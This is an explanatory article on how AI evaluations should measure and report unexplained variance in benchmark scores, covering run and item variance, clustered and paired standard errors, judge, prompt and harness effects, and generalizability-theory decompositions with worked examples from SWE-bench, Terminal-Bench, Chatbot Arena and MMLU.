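# How AI evaluations should report unexplained variance in scores

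## What does it mean for variance in a score to be unexplained?

An AI evaluation gives an AI model a series of tasks and scores its answers. Developers use these scores to compare models and decide which ones to release. Careful evaluators publish each score with an error bar, a range that should show how far off the score might be. But two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark and get scores further apart than their error bars allow. An evaluator can name and measure some causes of such a gap. The rest of the gap is unexplained variance, which is spread in the scores beyond what the evaluator's own account of the errors predicts.

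A benchmark consists of items, each a single question or task. The model receives an item in a prompt, the wording used to present the question and any instructions. On long tasks, such as repairing a software project, the model also works inside a harness, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes as the program that controls what the model sees, what tools it may use and when it keeps working. A run is one attempt at an item, or one pass through the whole benchmark, under fixed settings. Automatic tests can mark code, and an answer key can mark multiple-choice questions, but an essay needs a judge, which may be a person or a second model. The score is usually the average of the marks.

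Any of these parts can vary, and the basic measure of how much the score varies with them is the variance. If k runs give scores x₁ to xₖ with mean x̄, their variance is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1),

and its square root s, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the score. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if the evaluator repeated the sampling behind it. For the mean of k independent runs it is

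SE = s / √k.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × the standard error (with few runs the multiplier has to be larger, such as 2.26 for ten runs). Intervals built this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100 if the standard error accounts for every source of error, and most problems with them arise when it doesn't.

### Three things that people call noise

The most familiar kind of unexplained variance is random variation of known size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks in a minimal harness, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points, and its single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of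 the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, because rounding, batching and parallel computation on the servers differ from run to run.

Run-to-run error can be fully characterised even though it is unpredictable in each case. Nobody can say whether the next run of DeepSWE-preview will score above or below 31.4%, but an evaluator who knows the standard deviation can calculate how often a run will stray by two points and how many runs it takes to shrink the standard error to a given size. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. A typical pairing's standard deviation from run to run was larger than the whole spread between the six pairings' averages. From the distributions, they calculated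 that a comparison of three runs against three would favour the weaker pairing 28 to 44 percent of the time.

The more runs there are, the more precisely unexplained variance can be estimated. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents try to make programs run faster, gives standard deviations over three rounds that range from 0.6 to 3.9 points for eight agents. Three rounds are too few to conclude that some of these agents are six times as erratic as others. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation after three runs is between half and six times the observed one. Ten runs narrow that range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times, and 52 runs to between 0.84 and 1.24 times.

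An evaluator can know where rerun variation comes from without being able to predict it. In *AgentLens* (2026), five repeats of one configuration gave a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

People also use "noise" for systematic effects with known causes. For example, if a limit on the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per item cuts off long attempts, it lowers the score in every run, and averaging more runs does not remove the effect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a similar case, an experiment by Lewis (2026) on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Lewis kept the model and the tasks the same, allowed the model little room for text, and changed only how the harness managed that room. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, or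 from 25% to 43% of the tasks. If two evaluators used different versions of the harness, someone who knew which version each had used could predict the direction and rough size of the 17-point gap, but someone who didn't know would find it unexplained.

The remaining error is error whose cause, or even existence, nobody knows. Some of it is included in figures that look well measured. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their harnesses and the names of their models, but they reached the models through hosted services, which could change the underlying build or routing at any time without leaving a record. Their run-to-run spread includes the effect of any such changes, so they know its total size well but cannot say how much of it came from the model's own randomness. Systematic error, which measurement science defines as the average of infinitely many repeated measurements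 minus the true value, does not show up as spread at all. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns in its Technical Note 1297 that systematic error and its causes "cannot be completely known".

### Unexplained by which model?

An error model is a statement of what can push a score away from its target, with a size for each source. Whatever spread it does not account for is the residual. (Metrologists speak of dark uncertainty when results show uncertainty that the list of sources lacks.)

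Suppose an evaluator tests a model four times and gets 62, 64, 70 and 72. Her error model includes only rerun variation, which she knows from earlier work has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The four scores have a standard deviation of 4.8, so most of their variance is unexplained. Then she checks the logs and finds that the first two runs used one prompt and the last two another. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 67 add up to 68. The difference between the two prompts' averages, 63 and 71, accounts for 64 of that total, and the remaining 4 matches the known rerun variation. The scores are the same as before, but adding the prompt to the error model has moved nearly all their variance from the residual to a named source.

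Whether variance is unexplained depends on the error model as well as the scores, so the same data can be mostly unexplained under one model and almost fully explained under another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports an example in which a panel of three judges scored 141 items from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and judges' differing severity on particular items made up another 16.7%. An error model that omitted judges would therefore have left well over half the variance unexplained. Prompt wording made up less than 0.5%, so omitting it would have made little difference.

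Whether an effect counts as random or systematic can change in the same way. The effect of a prompt's wording is a constant offset if an evaluator uses one prompt throughout, but a source of variance if she draws prompts at random from a pool. NIST explains in the same technical note that the nature of an uncertainty component depends on how the corresponding quantity enters the mathematical model.

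*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a mixed model, a regression that estimates a separate variance for each source of variation, to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 AI models, 13 harnesses and 9 benchmarks. The regression includes terms for how well an AI model does on a particular benchmark and how well it works with a particular harness on that benchmark. A simpler error model would leave the variance from both in the residual.

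However, a label can account for some variance by chance. If the evaluator with the four scores had sorted them by time of day, with 62 and 70 from the morning and 64 and 72 from the afternoon, "time of day" would have taken 4 of the 68 units even if it had no effect. With enough labels, the residual disappears without any of them explaining anything. The main protection is repetition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that with one graded answer for each model on each item, a model's peculiar weakness on that item looks the same as an unlucky attempt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) runs every combination three times for this reason, since a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". Even when a source's share is well estimated, its cause may be unknown. The 43.8% for judges is the size of their contribution, and finding out why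 they disagree takes a separate inquiry.

### Error that adds no spread

If a 200-item benchmark has the wrong answer in its key for ten items, a model that always answers those ten correctly loses five percentage points. Evaluators all use the same key, so ten laboratories would all report scores that are five points too low on average, and the spread between their scores would be the same as with a correct key. More runs would shrink the standard error without correcting this bias.

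The standard formula for the expected squared error of an estimate separates the two parts:

expected squared error = variance + bias².

Unexplained variance is disagreement among scores that the error model does not predict. An evaluator who sees it knows that something is missing from the model. Unknown error is everything missing from the error model, whether or not it makes scores disagree. It can include a bias that all repeats of a test share, which repeating the test does not reveal. Ten laboratories whose scores agree perfectly may therefore have no unexplained variance and still have a large unknown error.

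Judges provide a more common example than answer keys. A language model that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Two judges with the same habit will tend to agree, so high agreement doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter points out. If the better answer comes first half the time on a benchmark, the habit may not change the average accuracy either. An evaluator can detect it by showing the same two answers in the opposite order and checking whether the verdict changes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* notes a similar limit to its own method, which measures reliability; checking whether the judges are correct requires ground truth from outside. No analysis of the spread in scores will find the bias until somebody re-marks the ten bad items or swaps the order of the answers. The bias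 then has a known cause, and the evaluator can correct for it.

### Error in estimating what?

A score can be in error only relative to a target, the exact quantity it should estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar items that could have been included. If pᵢ is the model's chance of getting item i right, benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average over the population.

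The choice of items is therefore a source of error for generalized accuracy but not for benchmark accuracy. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues show how much this matters. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random draw from a population, a single run with accuracy p has variance p(1 − p)/500. At 31.4%, that gives a standard error of 2.1 points, or a variance of 4.3. Reruns on the same tasks had a standard deviation of 1.0, so they account for about 1.0 of the 4.3, and the choice of tasks accounts for the other 3.3. Averaging ten runs cuts the rerun part to 0.1 but leaves the 3.3 unchanged. The standard error is then about 0.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.8 for generalized accuracy.

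NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes the same effect in results from 22 models. The usual error bar, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The summary also compares two tasks, one on tables of data and one on formal fallacies, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the fallacies task, but their performance varied more between questions. With the same number of items, a single run therefore estimates benchmark accuracy more precisely on the table task.

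Generalized accuracy rests on an assumption that is hard to check, because benchmark authors rarely draw their items at random from any definable population. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show what can happen when the population shifts. They scored each delivered program on a million flights from 2006, which reduced the standard error from the choice of flights to about 0.0005 on their accuracy measure. They warn that this standard error applies only to 2006 flights. On a million flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

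After choosing an estimand and specifying an error model, an evaluator still has to work out how much of the remaining variance can be traced to a cause, or at least reliably measured, with further work. The evaluator also has to decide how to report whatever is still unexplained so that readers can distinguish it from measured error.

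## What do published error bars cover, and what do they leave out?

Every error bar depends on an error model, whether or not the report states it. The error model lets some sources of error vary and treats the rest as fixed, so bars of the same width on two leaderboards can reflect different sources of error. The published bars described below cover variation from reruns, or from reruns and the choice of items, but none covers variation from the choice of prompt, judge or harness.

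### What evaluators publish

Most evaluators used to publish no error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described an industry practice of putting the highest score in bold, often without testing whether chance could explain the lead. Miller named two exceptions. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, had popularised confidence intervals for its ratings, and Meta's Llama 3 report gave simple confidence intervals for several question-and-answer benchmarks.

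Many published scores still have no interval. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of agents that use tools while dealing with a user, publish none, according to Solomon Messing's preprint *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Bjarnason and colleagues describe reporting scores from a single run as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards. A single run is enough to calculate an interval that covers the choice of items, so the cost of repeated runs can't be the whole reason intervals are missing.

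Other evaluators repeat the test and report how much the score varies. Messing quotes the GPT-5 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, in which OpenAI describes resampling "model attempts per problem" and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". He puts PaperBench, on which agents try to replicate AI research, in the same group, as well as the testing company Vals.ai and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reads the MLE-bench figures differently, as covering variation across items as well as runs, and an ordinary reader has little chance of working out what an error bar covers when two specialists disagree about it.

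The Llama 3 intervals do cover the choice of items. They use the formula for right-or-wrong answers,

SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n),

where s̄ is the share of the n items that the model got right. The formula treats the items as independent random draws from a large unseen population. Miller found two faults in Meta's use of it. Some benchmarks give partial credit, for which the formula tends to make the interval too wide. Others contain groups of related questions, for which it makes the interval too narrow.

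DROP, for example, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions, so the questions carry less independent information than their number suggests. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding the products of deviations within each group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same group. If answers within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation. With results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated that clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. In terms of precision, that leaves the 9,622 questions worth only about 1,030 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250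 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

Published error bars can also be unreliable on small benchmarks, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, if a model solves 20 items out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero.

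| Type of interval | What varies | What stays fixed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | Not stated | SWE-bench, Tau-bench |
| Rerun-only | Runs | Items, prompt, judge, harness | GPT-5 system card, PaperBench |
| Item-sampling | Items and runs | Prompt, judge, harness; ignores links between items | Llama 3 report |
| Clustered | Groups of related items, and runs | Prompt, judge, harness | Miller's recalculation for DROP, RACE-H and MGSM |

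### How item variance and run variance add up

The difference between a rerun-only interval and an item-sampling interval follows from a short piece of algebra. Suppose a model solves item i with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities over N items is p̄. An evaluator who picks one item at random and runs the model on it once gets a score of 1 with probability p̄ and 0 otherwise. That score has variance p̄(1 − p̄). By the law of total variance, the variance of a quantity is the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Here each item is a group, so

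p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This holds because, if m is the average of pᵢ², the first term on the right equals m − p̄² and the second equals p̄ − m, so they add up to p̄ − p̄². The first term is the variance between items, which arises because some items are harder than others. The second is the variance within items, which arises because the model does not always give the same answer to the same item.

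Suppose a model is tested on an invented benchmark of 100 items. It always solves 60, never solves 20 and solves the other 20 half the time. Its average accuracy is 0.70, so the total variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving item i, the average of pᵢ² is 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65, so the variance between items is 0.65 − 0.70² = 0.16. The variance within items comes only from the 20 uncertain ones and is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

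With one run per item, the rerun-only standard error is √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points, and the item-sampling standard error is √(0.21/100), or 4.6 points. The first is correct for benchmark accuracy and the second for generalized accuracy. It is a mistake to publish the 2.2 and let readers use it to draw conclusions about the model's general ability.

Repeating the test makes the mistake worse. With K runs per item, the item-sampling standard error is

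SE = √((item variance + run variance/K)/N).

Five runs reduce the rerun-only standard error from 2.2 points to 1.0, but the item-sampling standard error only from 4.6 to 4.1. An evaluator who treated all 500 answers as independent would get about 2.0 points, half the correct figure, because five answers to the same question give less information than answers to five different questions. In this example, even an unlimited number of runs would remove only 24% of the variance. Reruns help more on benchmarks where models answer less consistently. In a case Miller works out, where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

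Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove run variance, because this changes the model's behaviour and may only move the variance somewhere else. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so each success rate becomes 0 or 1. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and more runs can no longer reduce it. Wang measured a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run variance dominated comparisons between models at a temperature of 0.8, and item variance dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

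To estimate item variance, an evaluator can average each item's score over K runs and take the variance of those averages. The result still includes 1/K of the run variance, which the evaluator has to subtract. Wang tested this correction on pairs of models with five answers to each question of MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Without it, estimates of item variance were about 70% off even with 2,000 resampled questions, because every question's average contains leftover run variance and adding questions does not remove it.

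Item results also give a better estimate of run variance than overall scores do. In Wang's example of 100 coin-flip items with five runs each, an estimate based on the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers. An evaluator with three or five runs can therefore estimate run variance much more precisely than the wide ranges for standard deviations in the previous section suggest, as long as the random errors on different items are independent. If something shifts a whole run at once, such as an unannounced change to the hosted model, an estimate based only on the item results will be too low.

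### Comparing two models on the same items

Readers usually want to know which of two models is better. When both models attempt the same items, much of the item variance cancels, because a hard item tends to be hard for both. A paired comparison makes use of this by taking the difference between the two scores on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. If A and B are the two models' scores on an item,

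Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose a second model matches the first on the invented benchmark except that it solves the 20 uncertain items 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 74%, four points higher. If an evaluator ignores the pairing and runs each model once, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, far too large to detect a four-point lead. Averaging ten runs per model reduces it only to 5.7. Pairing gives 3.1 with one run per model and 1.2 with ten. The four-point lead is then more than three standard errors. Averaging helps much more after pairing because little item variance is left. The models differ on only 20 items, so item variance contributes only 0.006 to the variance of the per-item difference, while run variance contributes 0.092.

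Wang measured how often real comparisons look like this, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most of the benchmarks, run variance exceeded item variance once the models were paired. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per model to each question, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about one-sixth of the standard error from runs for two models being trained from the same starting point. A paired comparison of single answers put one of these models 1.7 standard errors ahead of the other, which most statisticians would not accept as significant. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

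Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The Llama 3 report gave 95% intervals of around seven points for single models, and many of the comparisons in its tables were too close to settle using those intervals.

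A reader who has only the published scores can still make a rough paired comparison. Wang found that, with one answer per item, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to that of one model alone, √(p(1 − p)/N). With 500 items and accuracy near 50%, this is 2.2 points, so a lead must be about 4.4 points to be significant. The rule fails on some tests, such as multiple-choice ones where models do little better than guessing. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and the calculations leave out clustering, so the rule may not hold for safety scores or essays marked by judges.

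Paired comparison also helps an evaluator decide how many items to use. Miller calculates that if two models' scores are correlated and don't vary between runs, a benchmark needs 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. With 198 items, answers that vary between runs, and one run per item, the smallest difference it could detect with the same probability is 13.2 points. Ten runs per item reduce this to 7.5 points. With enough runs, almost any consistent difference on a fixed set of items becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter.

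### Why more items can make an interval worse

Standard errors for items and runs shrink as the evaluator collects more data, but the effect of using one particular prompt or judge does not. The size of that effect varies widely. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found that prompt design moved accuracy by five to nine points on four benchmarks, and removing tools on one of them lowered the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 74% to 38%.

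Let τ be the standard deviation of scores across reasonable configurations, meaning combinations of prompt, judge and harness. If an evaluator picks one configuration at random and tests n items, the squared error to expect in estimating the average over configurations is

σ²/n + τ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single item's score. The usual interval includes only the first term. As n grows, it narrows around the result of the one configuration, and that result may be some way from the average.

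On a large benchmark, even a modest τ makes the usual 95% interval miss the average over configurations much more than 5% of the time. Suppose τ is two points and σ² is 0.21, as in the invented benchmark. The interval then contains that average 93% of the time with 100 items, 63% with 2,000 and 34% with 10,000. It is still right for an evaluator who only cares about the configuration she used, but few leaderboard readers care about one particular prompt wording.

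Messing tested the effect on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches from a public set of 100,000. Each match consists of a user's message and two models' answers. Three judge models scored both answers from 1 to 5 under each of five prompts, giving 15 judge-prompt combinations. He then simulated an evaluator who draws a sample of matches, uses one combination and calculates the usual 95% interval. He checked how often that interval contained the average over all 15 combinations. Coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but fell to 78% at 2,000. Intervals that averaged over judges and prompts, and allowed for the variance between them, contained the overall average at least 95% of the time.

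The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the wider intervals also allow for judges and prompts outside the 15 combinations tested, so with large samples they were bound to cover the average of those 15 too often. The 78% is specific to these three judges and five prompts, on single-turn English conversations. The target is also an average of the judges' verdicts, which may differ from what people think. When the judges chose directly between two answers, they declared a tie in 4.4% of cases, against about 35% for the human voters, and changing the prompt did not close the gap.

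MLCommons, which publishes one of the benchmarks Messing analyses, funded his salary for the work, and he has accepted a position at Google DeepMind. These financial ties do not affect his argument about sample size, which follows from the formula, but other researchers need to replicate the sizes of the effects he reports.

Messing's calculations show that the gain from selective publication also shrinks much less with more data when the scores come from a single judge and prompt than when they come from human voters. Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best, according to an earlier study that Messing cites. Choosing the highest of 27 noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. On the 4,676 matches, he estimates an expected gain of 45 rating points with human voters and 56 with a single judge and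 prompt. With 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard, he projects that the gain would fall to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with the single judge and prompt.

The problem is milder where configuration matters less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, Messing found that intervals without prompt variance had too little coverage only at the two smallest budgets, where they covered the true accuracy 91% and 93% of the time. The problem is more serious where judges must choose between answers with no detectable difference, as they did for most pairs in a study of political slant. The usual interval there covered the average over configurations 27% of the time. Widening the interval to account for judges and prompts, but still centring it on one configuration, raised coverage to only 56%. In this case the evaluator has to average over several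 configurations, because a wider interval around one of them is not enough.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Leaderboard entries use five attempts at each task, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, and the score is the average pass rate. The published intervals reflect only the spread of attempts within each task, so they treat the 89 tasks as fixed. Wang calls this incorrect for a benchmark meant to measure general ability. At 65% accuracy, the standard error for one run of 89 independently drawn tasks is 5.1 points, and five repetitions can reduce only the part that comes from variation between runs.

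Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses. He ranked the models by their scores under one harness, Terminus 2, and compared the 16 neighbouring pairs. The published intervals separated four pairs. He then calculated intervals that allowed for the choice of tasks and for how each model's score depends on the harness, and these separated none. The estimated standard deviation of this harness effect was 3.5 points per model, or about 4.9 points for the gap between two models. Harness variance alone therefore gives the gap a 95% margin of nearly ten points either way.

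Models with overlapping intervals may still differ, because requiring no overlap is a strict test. If two independent scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary test of the difference needs a gap of 2.8. Neighbours are also the closest pairs in a ranking, so models further apart may differ clearly even when neighbours do not. Harness variance belongs in the interval only if the claim is about a model in general. A company that has settled on Terminus 2 can leave it out, but still needs to allow for differences between its own tasks and the 89 in the benchmark.

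A standard deviation of 3.5 points may understate the variation for some pairings of model and harness. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that, on a corrected version of the benchmark, moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Anthropic found that scores also changed when it varied computing resources and kept the model and harness fixed.

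The correction was necessary because 28 of the 89 tasks had defects. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents and left the ranking almost unchanged. Neither the published intervals nor the wider ones could have included those 12 points, because all the agents on the original leaderboard had attempted the same defective tasks. Terminal-Bench has since released version 4.0, which removed eight tasks and fixed another 19.

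## How can score variance be divided among named sources?

To make an error bar cover the choice of prompt, judge or harness, an evaluator first needs to know how much each affects the score. She can't learn this from a test with one prompt and one judge. Educational researchers faced the same problem with exams, where a pupil's mark also depends on the questions, the examiner and the day. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a general solution, generalizability theory, which Robert Brennan set out at length in a 2001 textbook. The evaluator deliberately varies the factors in a pilot study, estimates how much variance each contributes, and uses the estimates to calculate the error of designs she hasn't tried.

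### Crossing the factors in a pilot

An evaluator first decides which conditions may change when someone repeats the test. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, notes that the right choice depends on how people will use the scores. A developer who wants to know whether an update lowered a score may need only the runs to vary. A customer comparing scores from two laboratories needs prompts, judges and harnesses to vary as well.

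Next she crosses the factors, which means every judge marks every item under every prompt. If one judge marked only the coding items and another only the essays, a gap between their averages could come from the judges or from the items, and no analysis could separate the two.

Crossing also reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose judge A gives an average score of 70 under the first prompt and 74 under the second, while judge B gives 66 and 62. The average across the two judges is 68 under both prompts, so the prompt has no overall effect. But switching to the second prompt raises judge A's average by four points and lowers judge B's by four. An evaluator who used only judge A would have reported a four-point prompt effect.

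The pilot then gives a variance component for each factor. In an invented example, an AI model answers 200 items afresh for each of four judges. After the evaluator removes the average of each item and of each judge, the variance left in the individual marks is 0.05. The four judges' overall averages have a variance of 0.00115. Random variation in the 200 marks behind each average contributes 0.05/200 = 0.00025 of this, even if the judges are identical. Subtracting it leaves a judge variance of 0.0009, or a standard deviation of 3 points. The items' averages over the four judges have a variance of 0.1725, and subtracting 0.05/4 for the same reason leaves an item variance of 0.16.

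The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls this the method of moments because it sets the observed variances equal to the values a statistical model predicts, then solves for the components. Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the component sizes that best fit the data and works better when the design has gaps.

### Projecting the error of other designs

Messing calls his version of the theory "total evaluation error". In a reduced form with items, prompts and judges, it treats each mark as a sum:

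mark = overall mean + item + prompt + judge + (item × prompt) + (item × judge) + (prompt × judge) + remainder.

The terms in brackets are interactions. Each term after the mean has its own variance. For a design with N items, V prompts, J judges and R runs of each combination, the squared standard error of the average score is

SE² = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NJ) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VJ) + σ²(remainder)/(NVJR).

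Each source's variance term shrinks only when the evaluation averages over more separate draws from that source, so adding items does not shrink the prompt and judge terms. The full statistical model also has terms for temperature and, when the evaluator tests several AI models, for those models.

The table below applies the formula to the pilot's components. Item variance is 0.16, judge variance is 0.0009, and if the judges don't disagree about particular items, the remaining 0.05 is run variance. In the first two rows, one judge marks one answer to each item. In the third row, three judges mark the same 1,000 answers, so the judge variance falls to a third but the run variance doesn't change.

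| Design | Standard error | Standard error if the judge is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one judge | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 items, one judge | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 items, three judges | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |

Using ten times as many items reduces the error by 0.3 points. Adding two judges reduces it by one point and requires only 2,000 extra marks and no extra answers from the AI model.

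Judges make up only 0.4% of the variance of a single mark in this example, because their variance is 0.0009 and the other two variances are 0.16 and 0.05. Averaging over 1,000 items divides the item and run variances by 1,000 but leaves the judge variance unchanged, so judges make up 81% of the variance of the average. A published percentage therefore means little unless the evaluator states the design and whether the percentage is a share of the variance of one mark or of the final score.

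The judge term belongs in the formula only if the judge is a random factor, meaning that the evaluator treats her judges as a sample from a larger set and wants to generalize to that set. If she will always use the same judge and makes no claim about others, the judge is a fixed factor and the standard error of 1.4 points is correct. Messing classifies each factor before fitting his model. He leaves deliberate design choices out of the variance and examines them through a sensitivity analysis, which shows the result under each option. One such choice is whether judges score answers from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers.

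Comparing AI systems calls for a different set of terms. A judge who is harsh on everyone lowers both scores equally and drops out of the difference, whereas a judge who is harsher on one system does not. Atul Anand, in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore projects the error in comparisons as

σ²(system × item)/N + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(system × item × judge)/(NJ) + σ²(run)/(NJR),

and takes 1.96 times the square root of twice this figure as the smallest difference that a test can detect. The second term again contains no N. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, going from 30 items to all 80 with one judge lowered the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 5.

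Projections are useful only if they predict what happens when the new design is used. In an April 2026 version of his preprint, Messing compared ways of spending the same budget on a pool of 200 MMLU items. Designs with a single prompt stopped improving once they had used every item, and a design that spent the remainder on other prompts had about half their error. He also fitted a model to 80% of his Chatbot Arena matches and projected how much using several judges and prompts would help in each of four categories. The projected gains and the observed gains in agreement with human voters had a rank correlation of 0.80. With only four categories, chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in six, so this is weak support for the projections.

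A pilot can be fairly small if its purpose is to choose a design, because identifying the largest variance component takes less data than estimating its size. Messing found that one pilot led to the same qualitative advice as a full run 4.5 times its size.

### One prompt in the MMLU pilot

Messing's decomposition of MMLU shows how much the result can depend on what the evaluator includes in the pilot. He crossed 200 items with four prompts, three AI models and three temperatures, and ran each combination eight times. Items accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the mean score, and all terms involving prompts for 2.7%. That 2.7% is for an average over four prompts. With one prompt, those terms would be four times as large and, if nothing else changed, would make up about a tenth of the variance.

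Messing had also written a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the responses to it were cut off, and he excluded it because it failed his requirements for the answer format. If he had kept it and scored the cut-off responses as wrong, the prompt terms would have made up 70% of the variance.

One extreme value can dominate a variance. Four prompts that score 79.5, 80, 80 and 80.5 have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Adding a fifth that scores 40 raises it to 18. The larger figure describes none of the prompts well, since four are within a point of each other and the fifth is 40 points away. Using it in a projection would also be misleading, because averaging over more prompts is a poor way to handle a fault that one added line in the prompt would fix.

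Excluding the prompt is reasonable if the evaluation is meant to measure the AI model's knowledge under competently written instructions. If it is meant to measure the score an arbitrary user would get, prompts with incomplete instructions should count, and the 70% figure is closer to the truth. Either way, an evaluator should write down the rule for including prompts before seeing the scores. Otherwise, she can change how much variance is attributed to prompts by choosing which ones to include.

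### Mixed models for right-or-wrong answers

The linear model adds each effect directly to the mark, which causes trouble when answers are simply right or wrong. A better prompt may add five points on an item that an AI model solves half the time, but it can't add five points on one that the model already solves 98% of the time. A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, avoids this by adding effects on the scale of log-odds. In its simplest form,

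ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the AI model's ability and β is the item's difficulty. An increase of 0.5 on this scale raises a success rate of 50% to 62%, but one of 94% only to 96%. The model is "mixed" because it can combine fixed effects, such as the abilities of the AI models under test, with random ones, such as the difficulties of items drawn from a population.

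An evaluator has to convert the results from log-odds back to accuracy. Suppose an AI model's ability is 2 and item difficulties are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The model solves an item of average difficulty 88% of the time, but its average accuracy across all items is about 78%, because hard items lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it.

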